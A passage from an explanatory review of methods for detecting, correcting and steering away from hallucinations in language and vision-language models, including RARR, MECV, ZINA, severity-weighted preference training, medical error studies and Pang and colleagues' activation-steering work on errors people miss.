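RARR can introduce errors or leave a passage inconsistent. It changed a correct statement that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC because it found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Gao and colleagues also point out that a claim supported by a source can still be false, since the source may be wrong or out of date.

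### A news-summary system from 2026

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes MECV, a system designed to reduce the dependence on one source and one judge. MECV uses Qwen-Plus, a language model from Alibaba, to extract up to ten claims from a summary. For each claim, it collects the first 2,000 characters of the news article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results. Two models from other companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read this evidence and rate how strongly it contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average rating exceeds 0.5, Qwen-Plus plans a correction and rewrites only the words at fault. The process runs for up to three rounds.

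Keeping Qwen-Plus off the jury responds to the problem with Volcano, since a model that judges its own work may repeat its own bias. But the averaging makes the system cautious. If one juror is certain a claim is false and the other is certain it is true, the average is 0.5 and the claim stays.

Xie and Ni tested MECV on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error. The average factual score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. On the 57 faulty summaries it rose from 67 to 69, and a separate language-inference model's estimate of how far they contradicted the correct versions fell from 72% to 69%. MECV left the 43 correct summaries unchanged, which is valuable in a newsroom, but it apparently left most of the planted errors in place too. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the system made no edits, so it corrected none of the errors. They nevertheless present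 this as evidence of robustness because the scores hardly changed.

MECV's reported lead of 22 points over RARR is not good evidence either. Xie and Ni did not run RARR themselves but took its score of 60 from *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025), which adapted RARR to news and compared three search engines. The two sets of scores are probably not comparable, since the uncorrected summaries in Xie and Ni's test scored 81.

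Three human evaluators were more favourable. On 50 examples, their average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, and readability barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic results. MECV edited only a small fraction of the 100 summaries, so if it edited as rarely in these 50 examples, the few edited summaries would have needed enormous gains to raise the average that much.

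### Finding the exact words to change

Language models often change more than they should when they copy out a corrected text, as Woodpecker's corrector did with the elephant description. In a later test, GPT-4o shortened "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine" although the phrase was correct. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the copying to an ordinary program. A detector model lists the wrong words and classifies each error as one of six types: object, attribute, number, relation, text visible in the image, or fact (such as the name of a person or place). The program marks those words in the description, and a reviewer model checks each mark in context and proposes a replacement, leaving the unmarked text unchanged.

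*ZINA* appeared at CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference. For training and testing, 211 annotators marked the errors in about 6,900 descriptions written by twelve models. ZINA's F1 score for finding and classifying errors was 45.2, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. A single model that had the same training budget but did all the work in one step scored 21.9, which suggests that dividing the work matters a lot. Still, 45.2 is low, and Wada and colleagues acknowledge that ZINA often misses errors.

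They also created 20,000 artificial examples with linked errors. A model that mentions nonexistent apples may also describe where they are, so a proper correction has to fix both claims. RARR failed to do this in a similar case, when it corrected a claim about Homer Simpson's fingers but not the conclusion that depended on it.

ZINA needs a detailed description written by a person as input, so it is not yet a tool for correcting descriptions of users' own photographs. That description appears to contribute much more than the image does. GPT-4o, given the same description, scored 27.0 without the image and 29.4 with it. The annotations are still useful by themselves. In them, relation errors made up only 8% of the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions, compared with 35% for attributes and 30% for objects, so RelCheck's new layers address a fairly small share of the errors a model like GPT-4o makes.

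### A commercial correction service

Microsoft sells a text-only version of this approach as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service for developers. It announced the correction feature in September 2024 in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, and its documentation still labels the feature a preview. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a customer submits a model's answer with source documents. The service looks for statements the sources do not support and can return a corrected text. For example, if the answer names a patient as Kevin but the source has Jane, the service changes the name to Jane. The service works best in English, according to the documentation, which gives no error rates for the corrections.

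The customer chooses the sources, so the service can only make an answer agree with them. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source gives the rate as 4.5% "as of July 2024", and the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction drops the date, which would warn the user that the figure might be out of date. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current.

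## The case for weighing errors by their risk to people

The correction systems described so far do not distinguish between errors that every reader would notice and errors that almost nobody would. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* that this overlooks much of what makes a hallucination dangerous. A reader who notices a false statement can ignore it or ask again, but one who doesn't may remember it as fact or act on it. Two models that make the same number of errors can therefore expose people to very different risks. Tests such as POPE and MME do not show this difference because they record only whether each answer is right or wrong.

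The main example is a photograph of a boat. Everyone who judged the false statement that the sky was "cloudless" caught the error, but only 20% caught the error in the statement that the boat was made of wood. The median response time for the statement about wood was 2.3 seconds, which suggests that people accepted it without really checking.

The argument assumes that someone compares the answer with the image. A blind person who asks a model to describe a photograph cannot catch the error in either "cloudless" or "wooden", and neither can a program that acts on the answer automatically. Whether an error is obvious or elusive also depends on the reader's knowledge, since a boatbuilder might see at once that the hull was not wood.

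### Testing what people notice

Pang and colleagues wanted to find out which errors people catch, so they had a vision-language model describe photographs from the AMBER benchmark in great detail. They prompted the model to guess at materials, brands and exact quantities, and forbade it to answer "unclear". This produced many errors, but probably not with the same proportions of different kinds as in ordinary use.

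Each test item paired a short statement with an image, and every false statement had exactly one wrong word. Forty volunteers, all native Chinese speakers aged 18 to 60, had 15 seconds per item to find the wrong word, or leave the item blank if the statement seemed correct. Pang and colleagues included correct statements so that volunteers could not assume every statement had an error. Five people judged each item, giving 4,470 responses.

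They sorted the false statements by how many of the five people found the wrong word:

| Class | Found by | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 4 or 5 people (at least 80%) | Any |
| Elusive | 0 to 2 people (at most 40%) | Any |
| Elusive | 3 people (60%) | More than 12 seconds |
| Neutral | 3 people (60%) | 12 seconds or less |

If someone ran out of time, their response time counted as 15 seconds. The final dataset leaves out the neutral class and has 1,259 samples: 689 correct statements, 351 obvious hallucinations and 219 elusive ones. At five responses per item, 4,470 responses cover only 894 items, and the paper does not explain the gap. Perhaps the volunteers did not judge all of the correct statements.

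Five judges are too few to classify a single error reliably. The 20% for the wooden boat, for example, is one person out of five. Suppose 60% of all readers would find an error. In a group of five, there is about a 32% chance that two or fewer would find it, making it "elusive", and about a 34% chance that four or more would, making it "obvious". The labels are more useful for comparing large groups of errors, because much of this noise averages out.

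The volunteers also knew to look for a wrong word. Ordinary readers usually aren't looking for one, so they may well miss more errors, although they can take longer than 15 seconds.

The type of claim is probably a poor substitute for testing whether people miss an error. Pang and colleagues describe obvious errors as mostly large mismatches with the scene, and elusive ones as mostly about materials, fine attributes and local relations. But in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the same thresholds for a later dataset, ITHV, and found very similar mixes of claim types among obvious and elusive errors.

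### Expected harm

The boat experiment measured who noticed an error, but not what happened to anyone who believed it. Pang and colleagues say only that elusive errors may pose a higher risk. The formula below is a simplification offered here for illustration and does not come from their paper:

expected harm = chance of the error × chance that the reader misses it × cost if the reader believes it

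Suppose an insurer uses a model to describe photographs of boats, and an employee compares each description with its photograph. The table gives invented numbers for three errors in that setting and one in a holiday album.

| Error | Chance of error | Chance of missing it | Cost if believed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer: fibreglass hull described as wooden | 10% | 80% | $500 | $40 |
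| Insurer: motorboat described as a rowing boat | 10% | 5% | $500 | $2.50 |
| Insurer: hull with a large hole described as undamaged | 2% | 5% | $100,000 | $100 |
| Holiday album: fibreglass hull described as wooden | 10% | 80% | $0 | $0 |

The first two rows support Pang and colleagues. The errors are equally common and equally severe, but the elusive one does 16 times as much harm. The third error is rare and obvious but does the most harm because it is so severe. In the holiday album, the elusive error is harmless. Ranking errors by verifiability alone works only if they are about equally severe, or if the more severe ones also tend to be the ones people miss.

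The formula leaves out the time readers spend catching errors and the trust they lose when they find one. It also wrongly treats the three factors as independent. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a study of medical advice from AI, warns that people are more likely to accept errors from a system that is usually right. Suppose a developer cuts a model's error rate from 10% to 1%, and readers, who now trust it more, miss 60% of the errors instead of 30%. Expected harm then falls by 80% instead of 90%. That is still a large improvement, but each remaining error is more dangerous because readers are more likely to miss it.

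Engineers already combine the same three factors. In failure mode and effects analysis, as *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes it, they score each possible failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. They then propose measures against the risks they identified.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted a version of this method to hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. A panel of eight experts settled on a list of 14 kinds of failure, and reviewers scored occurrence, severity and detectability on five-point scales. The reviewers assessed 36 summaries for four patients, and after two rounds they agreed well on severity and detectability. This suggests that people can score all three factors fairly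 consistently, at least in a small test. But the detectability scores are reviewers' judgements, whereas Pang and colleagues observed what people missed.

### Severity in training

Other researchers have focused on the last factor, how serious an error is. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced a form of preference optimization that prioritizes critical hallucinations. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) compared this method with their own variant and with ordinary preference training.

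The severity scale assigns 1 to a minor error, 2 to a moderate one and 3 to a major one. A bad answer's severity is the average over its errors, so adding minor errors to an answer with a major one lowers its severity score. An answer with one major error and three minor ones scores 1.5, while an answer with a single moderate error scores 2.

In ordinary preference training, the model learns to widen the gap Δ between the probability it gives the good answer and the probability it gives the bad one, compared with a frozen copy of itself. The gap is a difference of logarithms. The new variant subtracts a margin from it:

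loss = −log σ(β(Δ − λS))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and S is the average severity divided by 3. Alqahtani and colleagues set β to 0.1 and λ to 0.5. When the bad answer contains a major error, the model needs a wider gap to reach the same loss, so in principle it learns more from that pair.

With these settings, however, severity has so little influence that the variant is very close to ordinary training. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, a pair with a major error changes the model only about 2% more than a pair with a minor one, and the formula caps the difference at 4%.

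The results on LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary preference training, to 38.0% with the 2024 method, and to 36.0% and 40.3% with two versions of the new variant. On AMBER, all four trained models had false objects in 25% to 27% of their responses, down from 35.9%, and coverage fell by one or two points. The new variant also used other AI models to screen and repair its training pairs, so even the small differences may be unrelated to severity.

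These tests count an invented pedestrian and an invented cloud as one error each, so they could not have shown the main benefit of targeting the worst errors. A model that eliminated only those errors would barely improve its score. Alqahtani and colleagues also caution that their severity scale is not a calibrated measure of real-world risk.

### Severity in medicine

Medical researchers can define severity more concretely, by what an error would do to a patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes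 such notes.

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, of which 286 (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, which is true of individual errors. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors.

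Weighing errors by severity can also change which system looks better. One revised prompt left out less information than the original but produced slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. Counting hallucinations alone would have favoured the original prompt.

Some errors were both severe and hard to catch. About 30% of the hallucinations reversed a fact from the consultation, for example by denying something the patient had reported. Asgari and colleagues consider these the most worrying, partly because someone with only the note may be unable to tell which version is true.

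Their definition of a major error assumes that nobody corrects it, as does *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). In that study, a clinician graded 178 failures of an AI system on a scale from no harm to death, according to what would probably happen if someone followed the advice without further review. In the formula's terms, both studies measure the harm an error would do and set the chance of missing it to 100%. Pang and colleagues measure how often people miss an error, but not how much harm it would do. Multiplying harm by the chance of a miss requires measuring both for the same errors, as Bednarczyk and colleagues did in their small test.

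Wu and colleagues graded advice on 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. Depending on the AI system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were actions that the advice should have included but didn't. A reader can easily miss these omissions because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. Pang and colleagues' two classes do not cover omissions, since every error in their dataset is a wrong word.

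*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that the average error had low potential for harm. This is a reason to weigh errors by their risk rather than ignore them. If most errors hardly matter, a method that treats all errors alike spends most of its effort on the minor ones.

The grades are hard to get. Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 ratings from 29 physicians. AI judges would be cheaper, but *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' absolute scores agreed barely better than chance (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues automated part of their scoring, and the results matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors matched each other. But their software only compared the advice with a list of actions that physicians had already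 graded, so it did not have to decide how serious an error was.

Outputs graded as severe errors can go to a person for review instead of being corrected automatically. Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko (2025) propose this for critical outputs in *A novel hallucination classification framework*, although their experiments do not measure severity.

### The criticism of Woodpecker

Pang and colleagues contrast Woodpecker with their own method, which steers the model's internal states away from a chosen class of error. They write that Woodpecker applies "generic corrections to all non-factual tokens". They say this in their discussion of earlier research, and they did not run Woodpecker on their dataset.

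It is fair to call Woodpecker "generic", since it does not rank errors. But there is a case for not ranking them, because a developer who sells a correction service often cannot know whether a photograph belongs to a holiday album or an insurance claim. Without knowing the consequences of the errors, it is hard to say which deserve priority.

The rest of the description is inaccurate. Woodpecker checks only concrete objects and their easily visible attributes, not every token. Yin and colleagues' instructions also exclude questions that concern only a scene or place.

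The boat photograph shows how much this could leave out. To check the word "wooden", the pipeline would extract "boat" and might ask what the boat is made of. But the model that writes the questions could skip this one because materials are often hard to judge by eye. If it did ask the question, BLIP-2 might also answer "wood".

Woodpecker could also miss the "cloudless" error, which every volunteer caught. Its detector searches only for objects that the description presents as real, so it would not look for clouds. The pipeline might ask about the colour of the sky, but the answer "blue" would not contradict "cloudless". Woodpecker could therefore leave both errors in place, though a sighted reader would hardly need "cloudless" corrected.

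A more accurate criticism is that the errors Woodpecker can easily check may also be the ones readers are least likely to miss. This is plausible for an invented person in the foreground, but less so for a small object in a crowded background, which a detector may find instantly and a reader may overlook. Running Woodpecker on the 351 obvious and 219 elusive statements would show which class it corrects more often, but neither paper reports such a test.

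## Steering a model away from errors that people miss

Pang and colleagues reduce hallucinations while a model runs, rather than correcting its finished answers. They use the volunteers' results to derive two patterns in the model's internal states, one for obvious hallucinations and one for elusive ones, and remove either pattern. This form of activation steering needs only a few hundred labelled statements.

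### How the method works

At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands. We can think of the list as a point in space, and of a direction in that space as a pattern that can be weak or strong in the list.

To find a direction, Pang and colleagues give the model an image and a short statement and ask whether the two match. They record the internal states at the last few tokens before the answer. Then they average the states over the false statements of one type, average them over the true statements, and subtract:

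r = average state for false statements − average state for true statements

A statement counts as a hallucination here if it contains a wrong word, whether or not the model accepts the statement. The direction therefore reflects how the model processes an error it reads, which may differ from how it processes one it writes.

Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r, so there are roughly 140 to 180 candidates per error type. Pang and colleagues remove each candidate in turn and measure how much probability the model then assigns to wrong answers about false statements in a validation set. They choose the candidate whose removal lowers that probability the most, excluding candidates from the last tenth of the layers and any whose removal changes the answers to true statements too much. Each model ends up with an obvious direction and an elusive direction.

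The next step removes the chosen direction from an internal state x:

x′ = x − α(r̂ · x)r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, and the dot product r̂ · x measures how strongly the direction is present in x. The strength α sets how much of x's component along r̂ to remove. At 0 nothing changes, at 1 the component disappears, and above 1 it reverses.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the average state was (5, 4) for false statements and (2, 0) for true ones. Then r = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For a new state x = (4, 2), the dot product with r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so the component along r̂ is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). Subtracting all of this component (α = 1) gives (1.6, −1.2), and subtracting half of it (α = 0.5) gives (2.8, 0.4).

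Full removal moves both averages in this example to the same point, (1.28, −0.96). This erases the average difference between false and true statements at that layer and position, so one might expect the model to get worse at telling them apart. Pang and colleagues do not explain why removal helps instead. The selection step may be part of the reason, since they tried many candidates and kept the one that most reduced wrong answers.

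The formula is applied twice in every layer, at strengths of 0.7 to 0.9. At a strength of 0.8, two applications leave only 4% of the original component, although later layers can add some of it back.

The two directions can also be mixed:

r̂(mix) = (1 − λ)r̂(obvious) + λr̂(elusive), rescaled to length 1

The mixed direction is the obvious one at λ = 0 and the elusive one at λ = 1. If the obvious direction were (0.6, 0.8) and the elusive one (0.8, 0.6), an equal mixture would be (0.7, 0.7), rescaled to about (0.71, 0.71). Removing that direction completely from (4, 2) would give (1, −1).

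### Results on three models

Pang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, three small models with public weights. Each model was asked whether a statement matched an image and answered "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", so "Yes" is an error when the statement is false. The scores are the average probabilities of the three answers, rescaled to total 100%.

The researchers used 55% of the dataset to compute the directions, 20% to choose among them and 25% for the final test. The test set therefore had about 88 obvious errors, 55 elusive errors and 172 true statements. Each elusive error accounts for about 1.8 percentage points of the result on elusive errors.

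The table shows how steering changed the probability of each answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Statements | Obvious direction removed: wrong / right / uncertain | Elusive direction removed: wrong / right / uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious errors | −32.07 / +5.79 / +26.28 | −19.56 / +2.52 / +17.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive errors | −25.04 / +4.73 / +20.30 | −16.65 / +3.15 / +13.50 |
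| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | True statements | −3.26 / −0.64 / +3.90 | −1.26 / −3.66 / +4.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious errors | −8.06 / +9.14 / −1.08 | −17.42 / +16.99 / +0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive errors | −4.76 / +5.22 / −0.47 | −15.08 / +14.22 / +0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | True statements | −3.32 / +5.74 / −2.43 | +2.72 / −1.78 / −0.94 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Obvious errors | −35.26 / +32.75 / +2.51 | −17.53 / +18.51 / −0.88 |
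| LLaVA-OneVision | Elusive errors | −26.58 / +24.82 / +1.76 | −19.43 / +19.75 / +0.32 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | True statements | −1.78 / +1.39 / +0.39 | +3.99 / −3.27 / −0.71 |

The three changes in each cell should add up to zero. In LLaVA-OneVision's results for the elusive direction on elusive errors, they add up to 0.64, so the +0.32 is probably a misprint for −0.32.

Both directions reduced wrong answers about false statements in all three models, by 5 to 35 points. These changes don't show how many wrong answers remained. A later test by Pang and colleagues of the same models without steering gives a rough idea of the starting point, though it used ITHV, whose questions are more varied. The models correctly answered 50% to 66% of the questions about obvious errors but only 28% to 38% of those about elusive ones.

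Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved mostly by answering "Uncertain" instead of giving a wrong answer. Its wrong answers about obvious errors fell by 32 points, of which 26 went to "Uncertain" and only 6 to the right answer. Across both directions and both types of error, "Uncertain" accounted for 81% to 87% of the fall. Pang and colleagues describe the increase in uncertainty as limited overall, which is true of the other two models but not of this one.

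The change is still useful because an answer of "uncertain" gives the reader a reason to check. These answers rose by 14 to 26 points on false statements, compared with only 4 or 5 on true ones. But the change would do very little for a developer who wants a model that gives the right answer.

### A better judgement or a habit of saying "No"

In this test, "No" is the right answer to every false statement, so a model that merely became less likely to answer "Yes" would appear to hallucinate less.

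Testing on true statements is only a weak check for a general bias toward "No". Suppose a model gives "Yes" a 60% chance on a typical false statement and a 96% chance on a typical true one, and otherwise answers "No". A bias that halves the odds of "Yes" would lower these chances to 43% and 92%. Wrong answers about false statements would fall by 17 points and right answers about true statements by only 4, though the model would be no better at telling true statements from false ones. The elusive direction's results in LLaVA-OneVision look much like this.

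Steering along the obvious direction made LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B more accurate on both true and false statements, which a general bias towards "No" could not do. Steering along the elusive direction lowered accuracy on true statements in all three models. It may still have improved their judgement, but Pang and colleagues did not compare it with a simple shift towards "No".

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures this kind of bias directly, using pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It compares how often a model says "yes" with how often it should, and measures the model's accuracy on the pairs.

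Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show a related problem in text models. They computed a steering direction from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", and then reassigned the letters. In all five new arrangements, steering favoured the old letters more than the intended meanings, and in two it moved the model away from the intended meaning. On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letters.

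The problem could also affect Pang and colleagues' directions. They took the directions from states just before the answer, in a task where false statements always call for "No" and true ones for "Yes". Gao and colleagues found that the letter effect emerged mainly in later layers, and all six of Pang and colleagues' directions come from 64% to 81% of the way through the model. Asking the model whether the statement contains an error would test this, because "Yes" would then be the right answer to a false statement. If the direction represents the judgement rather than the answer word, removing it should still help.

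The practical benefit also depends on what share of statements are true. More than half of the dataset's statements are true, but the share would be much higher in a good model's descriptions. If nine statements in ten were true, removing LLaVA-OneVision's elusive direction would gain about two right answers per hundred statements and lose about three. That could still be worthwhile if missing an elusive error does much more harm than doubting a true statement. Removing the obvious direction would gain right answers on both elusive errors and true statements.

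### Does each direction work best on its own type of error?

At the strengths Pang and colleagues chose, removing the obvious direction reduced wrong answers more on both types of error in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-OneVision. Removing the elusive direction reduced them more on both types in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These absolute results do not support the paper's conclusion that each direction works best on the type of error it came from, because the matching direction was better in three of six comparisons. A developer who wanted the fewest elusive errors would have done better to remove the obvious direction in two of the three models.

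The matching does appear in relative effects. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the elusive direction reduced wrong answers than the obvious direction did. A negative number means the obvious direction worked better.

| Model | On obvious errors | On elusive errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −12.51 | −8.39 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +9.36 | +10.32 | 0.96 |
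| LLaVA-OneVision | −17.73 | −7.15 | 10.58 |

All three differences are positive, so the elusive direction always did relatively better on elusive errors. But with so few test statements, the first two differences could easily be due to chance. If the gap between the two directions varied by about 30 points from one statement to another, each difference would have a standard error of about 5 points. Only LLaVA-OneVision's difference would then stand out, at about two standard errors.

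Pang and colleagues got better evidence by varying the steering strength. At settings where the two directions reduced obvious errors by similar amounts, the elusive direction reduced elusive errors substantially more. They found this pattern in all three models and in both the validation and test sets. This comparison is fairer because it does not depend on which direction happened to be stronger at the chosen setting. However, all the settings use the same statements, so testing many strengths does not make the sample larger.

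They suggest that the better direction varied between models because removing the obvious direction improves basic reasoning, which helps weaker models more, while the elusive direction helps with harder cases that stronger models are ready for. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was indeed the strongest of the three on ITHV, but it is the only example of a stronger model. Another possible explanation is that, in each model, the selection step simply found a more effective direction for one type than for the other.

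### How distinct the directions are

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they are identical. The similarity between the obvious and elusive directions was fairly low in the early layers and rose steadily in deeper ones. Pang and colleagues infer that the two types of error share some representations in the deeper layers but differ enough in earlier layers to allow selective steering there. Yet steering generally worked best in the middle-to-late layers, and all the directions they selected come from those layers.

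Results from mixing the two directions also suggest that they share much of their useful signal. Pang and colleagues varied λ in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision with α fixed at 1. In both models, wrong answers about obvious errors and wrong answers about elusive errors were both least frequent at intermediate values of λ. If the directions were cleanly separate, the rate for obvious errors should have been lowest at λ = 0 and the rate for elusive errors at λ = 1. Because a developer would choose a middle setting for either type of error, λ is less useful for targeting one over the other.

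One possible reason is that mixing averages out noise. The obvious direction comes from about 193 false statements and the elusive one from about 120. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a similar method on a text model and found that directions computed from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Both of Pang and colleagues' sample sizes fall between these ranges. Pang and colleagues also chose the best of well over a hundred candidates using only about 44 elusive statements.

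Two examples come from LLaVA-OneVision. In one, a statement wrongly describes a person's knitted cap as a black beret. The model accepts the statement both when unsteered and with the obvious direction removed, but rejects it with the elusive direction removed. In the other, a statement wrongly describes the curtains as matching the pillows. Removing either direction makes the model catch this error, but without the elusive direction it also questions whether the room conveys a "sense of privacy". These examples illustrate the intended difference well, although removing the obvious direction corrected more elusive errors in this model on average.

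### Effects on other abilities

Pang and colleagues checked for side effects using the Chinese version of MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Unsteered | Obvious direction removed | Elusive direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMBench | 84.62 | 82.85 | 82.42 |
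| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | 84.09 | 83.81 | 83.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMBench | 86.84 | 86.65 | 85.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextVQA | 89.74 | 88.18 | 89.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MMBench | 88.32 | 88.67 | 88.27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | TextVQA | 85.99 | 86.11 | 85.93 |

The losses are small, at most 2.2 points, and LLaVA-OneVision lost almost nothing. But they stay small only when the steering is moderate. When Pang and colleagues raised α on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its TextVQA accuracy stayed fairly stable at first and then dropped sharply.

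*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) examined this trade-off in four text models and seven behaviours, including hallucination. Raj chose the strongest steering that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy, fixed the settings, and tested them on new data. On the new data, 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was one percentage point, and 72.7% did when it was three.

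Pang and colleagues' results would look reasonable by this standard. Two of their six settings, both in LLaVA-OneVision, lost less than a point on both tests, and all six lost less than three. But Raj's rule was stricter because it also accounted for statistical uncertainty, and Raj found that settings that passed could still damage abilities the chosen tests did not cover.

Sometimes the damage is much larger. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method for making a 70-billion-parameter model more honest lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points. The method was supposed to act only when the model's state looked dishonest, but it misclassified neutral text as dishonest. The same method did little harm when used to make the model more compassionate.

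### How reliably steering works

Steering can improve a model's answers on average and still make many of them worse. Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a chatbot's behaviour and attitudes. On average it moved the model towards the intended answer, but it moved the model away from that answer on about a third of the samples (from 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). Pang and colleagues report only averages, so steering could have made Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge quite a few statements worse, even though its wrong answers about elusive errors fell by 5 points.

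Researchers disagree about how to predict whether steering will work. Braun and colleagues found that it worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups of internal states overlapped less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the groups' separation and success across 50 behaviours. The results may be compatible, because the study of 50 behaviours measured only the distance between the groups' averages, while Braun and colleagues also accounted for how spread out each group was. For now, a developer has to test steering on the behaviour in question.

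Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions, because any disturbance can change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in generated stories. A random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the six strengths, though the learned direction had a much larger effect. Raj found that learned directions clearly outperformed both random ones and ones computed from shuffled labels. Pang and colleagues compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. Their largest effects are probably too big for a random direction to produce, but the obvious direction's 5- and 8-point effects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B are less convincing without this control.

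Steering directions often fail to transfer to new settings. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) tested them on 540 questions unlike those used to compute them and found no obvious effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that even changing the prompt can cause problems, and suggests that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour.

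Truthfulness may be a behaviour of this kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained simple detectors to recognize true answers from a model's internal states. Detectors trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on other such sets but did not work well on other kinds of task. A direction that represents errors in short statements about photographs may therefore not represent errors in statements about medical images or in long descriptions.

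Some evidence points the other way. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning. The effect depended much more on the dataset where the researchers applied a steering vector than on the dataset where they had trained it. For one model, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, but vectors trained on any of the datasets worked there. This resembles Pang and colleagues' results, in which the model mattered more than whether the steering direction matched the type of error.

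### From judging statements to writing descriptions

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their approach only on judging statements about images and did not aim to produce the best method for reducing hallucinations. They suggest combining it with more sophisticated techniques and extending it to video and safety-related uses.

The judging task is more like verifying a description than writing one. A model that is better at rejecting "The boat is made of wood" may still write it. Pang and colleagues did not count hallucinations in descriptions written by steered models or compare their method with Woodpecker, so it is unknown which method would leave fewer elusive errors in a description.

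Other experiments suggest that steering can reduce errors in descriptions partly by making a model write less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, examined VTI, a method that steers vision-language models with fixed directions. As they increased its strength, false objects became rarer and the answers became shorter. VTI had made the model more likely to choose the token that ends the answer. Another method, Nullu, shifted the model towards less common words without shortening its answers.

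Zhang and colleagues trace these side effects to how researchers compute the directions. VTI compares the model's states for an original image and a randomly disturbed copy. The disturbance affects many things besides hallucination, and the direction captures all of them. Their method, MESA, learns a disturbance that encourages hallucination while leaving the rest of the model's output mostly unchanged. It reduced hallucinations and preserved the model's usual way of writing better than earlier methods did.

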